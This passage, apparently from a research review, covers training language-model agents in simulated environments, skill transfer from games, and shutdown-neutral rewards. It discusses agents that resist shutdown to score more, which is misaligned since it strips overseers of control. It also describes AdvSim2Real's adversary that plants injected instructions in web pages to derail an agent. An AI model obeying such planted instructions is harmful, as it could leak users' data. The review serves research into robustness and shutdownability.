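| Software tools, no special instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 |
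| Software tools, with instructions to the simulator | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Search in fictional worlds, with instructions | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |

Simulator quality seems to matter in the first four rows. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 50.8 on the simulation test, about eight points below Qwen-AgentWorld, and the agents trained in it barely improved. But even the best simulator gave little or no benefit on software tools until the researchers gave it instructions on what to return at each turn. The instructions specified errors to return, results to withhold and the final state that counts as success. They made the simulation more accurate and more difficult, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

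For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it is less likely to mistake what it reads there for facts about the real one. After 60 training steps, the agent trained in the simulator scored 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the web, while an agent trained on a live search engine scored 45.6%. The simulated search results deliberately left out full answers, so the first agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per episode, while the second dropped to 1.5. This is good evidence that a simulator can teach an agent a chosen habit. The scores aren't a clean comparison of simulated and real search, though, because the two agents must have trained on different questions, since no real search engine has the invented facts.

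Learning to simulate can also improve an agent directly. The same kind of model was trained with reinforcement learning only to predict what an environment would return, with no further training as an agent. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on BFCL. The paper doesn't compare it with a model that had the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, so part of the gain may come from extra training in general.

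### DreamGym: replacing most of the real practice

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, which trains agents with PPO or GRPO inside an 8-billion-parameter world model. The world model writes out its reasoning and looks up similar recorded steps before it predicts the next state and the reward. It also generates variations of tasks that the agent completes on some attempts but not others. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

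| Training | Real steps taken by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

Across three models and two algorithms, training in DreamGym alone did worse than training in the real environment in all six comparisons on ALFWorld, by 2 to 9 points, and in four of six on WebShop. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that it matches real training on both. On WebArena, DreamGym training always did better, but real training was a weak baseline there because the team could run only four sessions at once and the official checker misjudged some tasks. They also report WebArena success rates above 30% in the text, but the highest in the results table is 14.5%.

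The zero in the table counts only the agent's own steps. The world model learned from 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena, which amount to tens of thousands of real steps per environment. DreamGym is more convincing as a warm-up. Agents that trained in it first and then took 5,000 real steps beat agents trained with 80,000 real steps in nine of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld.

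The paper also proves a lower bound on the real improvement from one update made in the simulator:

$$\text{real gain}\;\ge\;\text{estimated simulated gain}-\text{penalty for update size}-2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any state and action, and $\varepsilon_P$ is its largest error in the probabilities of the next state. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward for a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

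With $\gamma=0.95$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the last term is $40\,\varepsilon_R+1520\,\varepsilon_P$. If the only reward is 1 for success, the real gain can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon_P$ passes 0.07%. Both errors are also worst cases, so a single malformed command that the simulator always accepts and the real software always rejects makes $\varepsilon_P$ equal to 1. The theorem shows which errors can cancel out a simulated gain, but for realistic simulators it doesn't guarantee any gain in the real software.

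### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a definition from robotics. The gap for a policy $\pi$ is

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same measure of performance in the simulator and in the real environment. They sort the causes into four kinds. The table pairs their examples with errors that the researchers behind *AdvSim2Real* found in their own simulator and judge.

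| Mismatch | Example from Liu and colleagues | Example from *AdvSim2Real* |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A user writes in Chinese to an agent whose tools expect English values | The page has a different text format in the browser |
| Actions | Two tools have the same name | The simulator accepts a command that the browser rejects |
| Transitions | A real service times out | The simulated page shows a value that nobody entered |
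| Rewards | Training ignores the cost and delay of a tool | The judge accepts a wrong sum |

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% for requests in English to 28.5% for requests in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a value in the user's language.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured all four kinds on 21 models, using 199 tasks that require a single tool call. Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and confusing duplicate tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. An error message in response to the first call lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading names or descriptions of a tool's cost and speed lowered it by about 40. Zhou and colleagues classify this last change as a reward mismatch, but it alters only text that the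 agent reads, so it could equally count as an observation mismatch. Larger models were not reliably more robust to errors or misleading descriptions.

A standard remedy in robotics is *domain randomisation*, which varies the training environment widely so that the real one is less likely to be unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues applied this to a 3-billion-parameter model, using GRPO to train the model on tasks with altered wording, tools and descriptions, but no failing calls. They report that this closed 27% of the gap on failing calls, compared with training on clean tasks. The untrained model's accuracy after an error message was about 37%. Training on clean tasks lowered this to 32%, and training on altered tasks raised it to 41%, so roughly half of the reported benefit came from avoiding the damage caused by training on clean tasks.

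### How AdvSim2Real trains the agent

*AdvSim2Real* uses a world model for both tasks and attacks. It trains three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one as a task writer, one as an adversary and one as the web agent. Two other models stay frozen: WebWorld-14B, which predicts the pages, and Qwen3.8-27B, which judges whether the agent completed the task. Every version of the agent therefore faces the same simulator, but the frozen models' errors also persist throughout training.

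The first stage has three rounds, each with three steps:

1. The task writer proposes goals, each with a starting page, and the agent attempts each one several times.
2. The task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. It uses R-Zero's formula, but with the judged success rate in place of the solver's agreement with itself. Repeated or never-solved tasks earn less or nothing.
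3. The updated task writer proposes new tasks, and the agent trains on those with group-relative advantages.

The agent's update also gives more weight to tasks of medium difficulty. It multiplies each advantage by the value of the same formula, with a minimum of 0.1. A task the agent completes once in six attempts gets a weight of one third. Even so, in the first recorded update, 178 of 300 groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal.

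The second stage freezes the task writer and trains the adversary and the agent in turn, again for three rounds. The software first saves several attack-free runs on tasks that the agent completes at least half the time. The adversary then writes an instruction to plant and chooses the step at which it appears. The software replays each saved run up to that step, the world model adds the planted text to the next page, and the agent continues from there.

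The adversary earns a reward only for a *success flip*, in which a run that succeeded without the injection fails with it:

$$R_A=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,b_i\,v_i}{\sum_i c_i}-\lambda\,\frac{n-1}{N}.$$

For saved run $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the original run succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if the attacked version failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the planted text appeared on the page. The second term penalises repetition, where $n$ is the number of similar injections among the $N$ valid proposals in the same comparison group.

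Suppose five of six saved runs succeeded without an attack. With the injection, four of those five fail, but the injected text is visible in only three of the four. The adversary's reward is therefore 3/5 = 0.6 before the penalty. The sixth run is excluded because it failed without any attack. If the adversary were rewarded for every failure, it could gain reward from tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

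The reward doesn't check that the task remains possible after the injection, so the adversary can be rewarded when the simulated page loses a button the agent needs. It also rewards some flips that happen by chance, because a replay doesn't reproduce all the randomness of the original run. In the later tests, 5.5% of matched pairs flipped the other way, from failure without an attack to success with one.

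Half of the agent's training tasks contain new attacks, a quarter contain attacks from earlier rounds, and a quarter contain no attack. The agent earns 1 for completing the task, 0 for failing but avoiding the action the adversary specified, and −1 for any other failure. The attacks from earlier rounds help prevent forgetting, as the stored attackers do in ARLAS.

All of these rewards depend on the judge, which sometimes makes elementary mistakes. It accepted two runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct total was 21,042. During the first stage, it received only the first 1,500 characters of each later page, which sometimes cut off fields that the agent had filled in. The paper doesn't measure how common such errors were.

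### Results with and without attacks

The test consists of 150 form-filling tasks, such as choosing a shipping priority according to the rules on the page. Each form has two fields that the agent must leave alone and two buttons that it must not press. The attacker can make one injection per episode. The attackers are the three adversaries saved during training and Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that had no part in the training.

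| Agent | Simulator, no attack | Simulator, trained adversaries | Simulator, Kimi-K3 | Real browser, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% | 25.56% |
| After task training | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested | 44.44% |
| After task and adversarial training | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% | Not tested |
| After adversarial training only | 76.67% | 57.04% | Not tested | Not tested |

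Attacked completion against the trained adversaries rose by 9.41 points in total. Task training added 6.27 points, before the agent had encountered any injections, and the adversarial stage added the other 3.14. This split depends on the order of the stages, since adversarial training alone raised attacked completion by 8.97 points. The gains from the two stages overlap, probably because both give the agent practice at filling in forms.

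Some of the improvement looks like resistance to attacks. The trained adversaries made the original agent fail in about 43% of the runs where it succeeded without an attack, and the final agent in 36%. But the agent's training had included attacks from these same adversaries. The adversarial stage also helped least against the newest adversary, with a gain of 1.11 points compared with 5.78 against the oldest. All these figures come from repeated tests of an agent that was trained only once.

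The simulated attacks are also an imperfect model of real ones. The trained adversaries attempted an injection in only 67% to 81% of episodes, and the exact text they asked for appeared on the page in fewer than 0.5%. In 13% of the cases where an attack turned a success into a failure, the agent took the same actions as before and only its final message changed. In one such pattern, the planted warning led the simulator to report that the submission was blocked, and the agent passed this on to the user. An outsider who can only add text to a real page couldn't normally stop its form from working.

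Kimi-K3 is a better test because the agent had not trained against it, and the world model displayed its planted text in most episodes. The final agent's task completion rate was 7.72 points higher than the original agent's. This gain could come from either stage, because the researchers did not test the agent against Kimi-K3 between task training and adversarial training. The rate of unfinished episodes suggests that much of the gain came from task training. Under attack by Kimi-K3, the original agent ran out of turns without a final message in 28.3% of episodes, compared with 15.4% for the final agent. In the browser runs, the main improvement from task training was also in finishing the task.

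### What the browser runs establish

For the last column of the table, the researchers served the same 150 starting pages in a real Chromium browser, without the world model. Fixed code, instead of the judge, checked the submitted form. Strict success required every value to be correct, the protected fields to be unchanged and the forbidden buttons to be untouched. The strict success rate rose from 25.56% to 44.44%, and the share of correct fields rose from 52.5% to 73.2%. This is strong evidence that skill learned on predicted pages can carry over to software that executes the agent's commands.

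The agent improved largely because it submitted the form more often. The share of episodes in which it never submitted the form fell from 16.2% to 2.0%, while the share in which it submitted at least one wrong value fell only from 58.0% to 50.7%. On tasks that ask for the cheapest option meeting several conditions, every version of the agent failed the strict check in all 60 attempts, although the judge in the simulator had accepted 40% to 58% of attempts at these tasks.

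Liu and colleagues' definition of the gap requires the same measure in the simulator and the browser, and the judge scored both. By its verdicts, the original agent completed 74.9% of tasks in the simulator and 31.1% in the browser, a gap of 43.8 points. Task training in the simulator reduced the gap to 29.6 points, so most of it remained. Rejected commands explain little of the remaining gap. After training, the agent issued at least one in 67 of 450 episodes, down from 132, but they were the sole cause of failure in at most 2.9% of episodes.

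The transfer is also somewhat narrow. The browser was real, but it displayed the benchmark's own pages rather than live websites with unfamiliar layouts, and a third of the 150 tasks are close variants of eight originals.

More importantly, the browser runs used only agents from before adversarial training and included no attacks, so they show that capability transferred but don't test whether robustness did. Testing that would require planting the same injections in the browser's pages and running agents from before and after adversarial training on those pages. The fixed check could then measure completion without relying on the simulator or the judge.

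## Do skills from games and small text worlds carry over?

Agents trained on simulated pages faced the same forms and tasks when they moved to a real browser. Moving a trained agent to an environment with different tasks, commands and observations is a harder test. Researchers have tried this between small text worlds, and from games to mathematics and other reasoning problems.

### Five environments, one at a time

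Xi and colleagues also trained agents in a single environment and tested them in all five environments from their task-order experiment. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, with one agent per model size in each environment, for a total of ten agents. Each agent attempted every test task eight times, with up to 20 turns per attempt. The table shows the scores for the larger model, with scores in the training environment in bold.

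| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Average change away from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | |
| ALFWorld | **92.00** | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | **88.79** | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | **46.12** | 35.25 | 47.07 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | **80.88** | 38.30 | +6.65 |
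| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | **86.50** | +4.75 |

Across both model sizes, training raised agents' scores in the environment they trained in by 15 to 79 points, averaging 46. In unfamiliar environments, the average change per agent ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points, with an overall average of +3.4, so about 7% of the gain carried over. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

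Results depended heavily on the test environment. Every agent trained elsewhere improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, while ten of the 12 losses were on ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute the losses in those two environments to strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. But TextCraft also checks commands strictly and gives a reward of 0 or 1. It matches ALFWorld on all five properties in their own classification, so those properties can't explain why skills carried over to TextCraft and not to ALFWorld.

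The clearest success was transfer from SearchQA to WebShop, where training on search questions added 7.7 points for the smaller model and 18.5 for the larger. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole shopping instruction into the search box and picks an item from the wrong category. The trained model searches for the key details and finds the right product. Training on WebShop helped much less with SearchQA, adding about 2 points.

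An agent may score low in a new environment because of the format of its observations rather than a lack of skill. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested this with the survival game Craftax in *GlyphBench*, a collection of more than 360 text games. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it saw the map as a grid of characters, 3.7% when it saw an image, and 0.3% when it read a list of coordinates, although each figure averages only five episodes.

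### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also took the 7-billion-parameter agents trained in one environment and trained them further in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. They report that these agents did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there, and largely kept their skill in the first.

Twenty agents each trained in one environment and then in a second. After the second stage, their scores in the first environment had fallen by 2.0 points on average, and by more than 3 points in seven of the 20 cases. The largest drop was on TextCraft, from 80.88 to 71.63, after training on SearchQA. In the second environment, 15 of the 20 agents scored lower than an agent trained only there, and the average shortfall over all 20 was 2.3 points. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then on BabyAI scored 75.59 on BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for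 one trained on BabyAI alone. A single model can therefore learn two environments with a modest loss in performance, but training in one environment usually didn't lead to a higher final score in the next.

Skills the agent gained indirectly, by training in other environments, were more fragile than those it trained directly. Training on TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.30, but further training on BabyAI lowered it to 23.00. An agent trained on WebShop itself still scored 86.38 there after training on BabyAI. Similarly, an agent trained on ALFWorld scored 72.91 on BabyAI, but further training on WebShop lowered that to 49.65, well below the untrained model's 67.00.

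The order of the two stages also mattered, but which order was better depended on the environment. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10.0 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order, but 10.7 points lower on WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute the gains to going from easy to hard.

Finally, they trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or in a random mixture. The two approaches ended with similar scores, although the agents trained in sequence forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA. The result is useful for a developer who can train an agent in the environments where it will work. But the experiment doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar environment, because the agents had trained in all five.

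### Does BabyAI's list of actions cause the damage?

Training on BabyAI lowers the agent's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25, the largest drop in the table. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent learns to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and then struggles in environments without one. They base this explanation on reading individual episodes.

Some of the paper's scores count against dependence on the list as an explanation. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The larger model improved on TextCraft and ALFWorld after BabyAI training, although neither provides a list at each turn. Dependence on the list might still contribute to the larger model's fall on WebShop, but it doesn't predict where agents will do badly.

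For a class project at Stanford, two students tested the explanation directly by training the 3-billion-parameter model on BabyAI twice, with 300 GRPO updates each time. One version saw the list at every turn, and the other saw only general examples of the command format.

| Training | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without the list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| With the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
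| Without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

When the students hid the list, both trained agents' performance fell by a similar amount, so training with the list created little extra dependence on it. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld made no difference. The students conclude that the list doesn't cause the poor transfer.

The ALFWorld column is too weak to support that conclusion. The students tested 80 games, so a score of 0.013 is a single success, and an agent that starts there has almost no room to decline. Training also added only 0.05 on BabyAI, while Xi and colleagues gained 25 points with the same model, so it may have changed the agent too little to harm its performance elsewhere. The students also tested neither WebShop nor the larger model, where the fall occurred. The middle column is better evidence, but it comes from one training run per version.

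### Rich observations and long plans

Another possible explanation is that skills carry over better when the training environment has rich observations and requires long plans. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. They measured richness by the average number of characters per observation, and planning by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps.

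The untrained model scored close to zero on WebShop and SciWorld, so a drop in those scores would have been undetectable. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models, one trained with 20 updates of reinforcement learning on WebShop and the other trained to imitate episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The next table gives results for the second model in percentage points, and its last column averages the changes in the three unfamiliar environments.

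| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Change at home | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Unlike Xi and colleagues, they found losses almost everywhere. This may be partly because the starting model had just learned three of these environments by imitation, and further training elsewhere could erode what it had learned.

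Training in a more realistic environment didn't necessarily preserve other skills better. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, yet training on it lowered the SciWorld score less than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms. The evidence that richness and planning matter is weaker, because it comes from four environments. Three of them differ by only two steps on the planning measure, and that measure depends heavily on how often the starting model fails.

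The losses elsewhere also follow the gains in the training environment fairly closely, so an agent may forget more when it learns more. Liu, Guan and colleagues checked this by training for longer on Sokoban. After 300 updates, the gain on Sokoban reached 68.4 points and the average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7. That loss was still smaller than the 6.7 from training on ALFWorld, but no longer smaller than the loss from training on WebShop. Both the environment and the amount of learning seem to affect how much an agent forgets.

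### Adding irrelevant text

To test the effect of richness directly, the researchers added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. For example, the text might describe a blue wall in an ALFWorld room, or a monitor showing a random page from WebShop.

Across 15 comparisons in unfamiliar environments, the extra text raised the success rate in 11, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The average drop from the starting model's success rate shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0. With the extra text, the agent beat its starting model in only one comparison. In that case, an agent trained on WebShop reached 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without the text and 21.9% before training.

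This is causal evidence that the added text helps. The researchers also regard it as causal evidence for richness, but the text made the observations more varied as well as longer. The agent may benefit from practice at ignoring distractions, in which case long observations without distractions wouldn't have the same effect. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time could help separate the effects of length and variety.

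The way the model is trained made a larger difference in some cases. When an agent trained on ALFWorld wrote out its reasoning before each action, it scored 30.5% on WebShop. Without written reasoning, during training or testing, it scored 1.0%. The effect wasn't uniform, since agents trained on WebShop did better on Sokoban without written reasoning. (The paper also reports relative declines of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate.)

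Imitation training before reinforcement learning helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the imitation-trained model's WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the other starting model's fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. This benefit didn't extend to Sokoban, which wasn't in the imitation data. Reinforcement learning on WebShop lowered the imitation-trained model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% and left the other model's almost unchanged.

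### SPIRAL: from self-play to mathematics

Other studies test whether games can improve a model's reasoning in general, not just its performance in other agent environments. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model learns by playing three text games against itself: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *SPIRAL* then tests the model on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, without any training on such problems.

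The opponent improves along with the model, so the win rate stays between 50% and 52%, the range many curricula aim for. When the model trained against a fixed opponent (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than they did with the improving opponent.

Self-play needs a baseline that allows for unequal roles. For each game $G$ and role $p$, *SPIRAL* keeps a running average of returns and subtracts it:

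$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p}+0.05\,R_p,\qquad A=R_p-b_{G,p}.$$

If the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an average return of 0.4, the second player's average is −0.4. When each player's average is used as a separate baseline, a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player 1.4, ignoring the small update to the average. Without separate baselines, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

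The next table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks. The middle column shows scores for models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
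| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains are large for the three base models, which haven't had the usual training to follow instructions, and small for the other two. A base model can lose marks on a problem it can solve, for example by rambling or by failing to put its answer where the grader looks for it. The games reward reasoning first and then giving one clearly marked answer, so some of the 10.5-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Base could come from this habit alone.

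*SPIRAL* uses controls to test other explanations for its gains. Training against a random opponent caused the model to collapse, so simply receiving rewards isn't enough. Imitation also teaches a model to reason and then answer, and it produced more than half of the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base but little of it for Octothinker. *SPIRAL* doesn't include a comparison with a base model trained only to answer in the required format and at a suitable length.

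The game results also suggest that ordinary post-training could produce much of the improvement. Over six games, the multi-game model won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7% for the base model. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. The similar rates of case analysis are consistent with the skill having come from the games but don't establish it, because case analysis is common in mathematics anyway.

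### STRATAGEM: rewarding abstract reasoning

Winning a game doesn't require reasoning that works elsewhere. "A king beats a queen" helps in poker and nowhere else. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore use GPT-4 to score the reasoning in *SPIRAL*'s three games. They change the advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}}=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi,$$

where $\varphi$, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract the reasoning is, and $\psi$, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn.

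The multiplication has an odd effect on lost games. If a loss gives an advantage of −1, highly abstract reasoning receives the full penalty, while reasoning tied to the game receives none. The first term therefore favours abstract reasoning only when such reasoning wins more often than the baseline. The second term rewards progress in the reasoning whatever the result.

STRATAGEM raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%. On AMC-23, another competition set, the trained model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the base model and 45% for the researchers' own run of *SPIRAL*. The test sets are small. The AIME gain is three more problems out of 30, and the *SPIRAL* run solved two fewer of the 40 AMC-23 problems than the base model.

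That last figure conflicts with *SPIRAL*'s own results, where the AMC-23 score rose from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. It is therefore uncertain how much playing these games helps, even for the same base model.

The study also compares STRATAGEM with *SPIRAL* on an instruction-tuned model, where STRATAGEM scores higher on all five benchmarks. But the study doesn't report that model's scores before game training, so it is unclear whether either method improved the model. GPT-4 also gives higher scores to a particular way of writing, so controlling for format and length matters more here than in *SPIRAL*.

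### GlyphBench: games against mathematics and code

Creus Castanyer and colleagues avoided one of these difficulties by starting from Qwen3.5-4B, which already solved 85% to 90% of AIME problems. They trained it on 100 games for 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. For comparison, they trained two more copies with the same algorithm, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems.

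They tested all of them on Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers. The test used 31 kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind and three attempts per problem. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

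Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. The interval reflects the choice of test problems but not variation between training runs, and there was only one run of each kind. The ranking also depends on the token limit. Mathematics training came first at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and there was no clear difference at 16,000. Even at the full length, the model trained on mathematics solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.74% against 74.19%.

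Shorter responses could explain much of the study's improvement over the untrained model. Before training, 22.55% of responses hit the length limit and were cut off. After game training, only 6.54% were, and the average response shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Cut-off responses fell by 16 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 7.4 points. The model may have learned mainly to reach a conclusion in time. Each turn in game training had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so a response that exceeded it without naming a move would have wasted the turn.

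Results on other tests fit this explanation. On a set of mathematics competitions with a limit of 65,500 tokens, accuracy barely changed, from 78.55% to 78.42%. Neither SWE-bench Verified (9.60% to 7.20%) nor a harder set of software tasks (7.99% to 8.85%) showed a clear change. But on Reasoning Gym, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy also rose on the 23 kinds of problem that don't resemble games, from 48.5% to 58.1%. Finishing a correct line of reasoning sooner is a useful skill, even if the model hasn't learned to solve harder problems.

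Creus Castanyer and colleagues also cite *Play to Generalize*, which reports that training on visual arcade games improved a model's results on MathVista and MMMU, two tests that include images. Here too, the higher scores could come from better reasoning or just from more complete and better-formed answers.

### Opponents and attackers

None of these studies measures robustness to an adversary. Xi and colleagues, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, the Stanford project and *GlyphBench* all measure skill on new tasks without an adversary. *SPIRAL* and *STRATAGEM* include an opponent, but they measure how often the model wins and how well it reasons.

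Poker opponents can bluff, but they can make only legal moves, and the game identifies them as opponents. Learning to beat them gives a model no practice at spotting an attacker's instructions in a web page or an email. A more skilful agent might even be easier to exploit, as more capable models tended to be in AgentDojo's 2024 tests.

The irrelevant text in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* comes closest to an attack, because the agent has to separate it from the text that matters. But details such as a blue wall aren't instructions. An agent could learn to ignore them and still obey an instruction on the same page to send a password to a stranger.

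## Do methods from gridworld agents work on language models?

A reward meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown is the clearest example of a method moving from gridworld agents to language models. Another method, searching for situations in which an agent fails, came from work on game-playing agents.

### DReST: a reward for having no preference about shutdown

An agent that scores more the longer it runs has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length, a condition called POST. Here, an agent counts as preferring one option to another if it always chooses the first, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random. The trained agent should therefore pick an episode length at random and do as well as it can within that length.

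Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward for this called DReST. The agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays the end of the episode. It plays the same grid many times, with no memory of earlier attempts. In attempt $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$r=\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

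where $n$ is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in an attempt of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction rewards the agent for doing well within the chosen length. The power of $\lambda$ lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen more than its share of the time.

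Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short attempt, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. It makes two attempts and always takes the best coin for its chosen length, so $c/m$ is 1. The first attempt earns 1 either way. The second earns $0.9^{1/2}=0.95$ if it has the same length as the first, and $0.9^{-1/2}=1.05$ if it doesn't. Always pressing the button therefore earns 1.95 in total, while pressing it half the time earns 2.00 on average. If the reward were just the value of the coin, always pressing would earn 8 and pressing half the time would earn 6.

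The attempts must look identical to the agent, because an agent that remembered its first attempt could earn 2.05 by alternating between lengths, without choosing randomly. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for agents without such a memory, the best policy chooses each length equally often and always collects as much as that length allows.

### From random lengths to leaving shutdown alone

Outside a simple grid, an action rarely fixes the length of an episode and usually just changes the odds of each length, so an agent trained to choose lengths at random may not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply "Neutrality+", which means that the agent adds up an option's expected value given each possible length and ignores how likely each length is.

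For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that people will shut an agent down early. The agent will score 10 if they do and 20 if they don't. It can spend 1 point to cut the chance of early shutdown to 10%. This raises its expected score from 15 to 18, so an ordinary agent would do it. But it lowers the score for both episode lengths, from 10 to 9 with early shutdown and from 20 to 19 without it, so an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ doesn't spend the point.

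The further conditions are meant to describe any competent agent. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates them to someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. That is a good reason to expect consistency from a capable agent, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network is consistent in this way.

### Results in gridworlds

The first DReST agents were tables of action probabilities, which Thornley and colleagues trained and tested in the same grid. They measured *neutrality*, the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. They also measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and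 0.94 for agents trained with an ordinary reward.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
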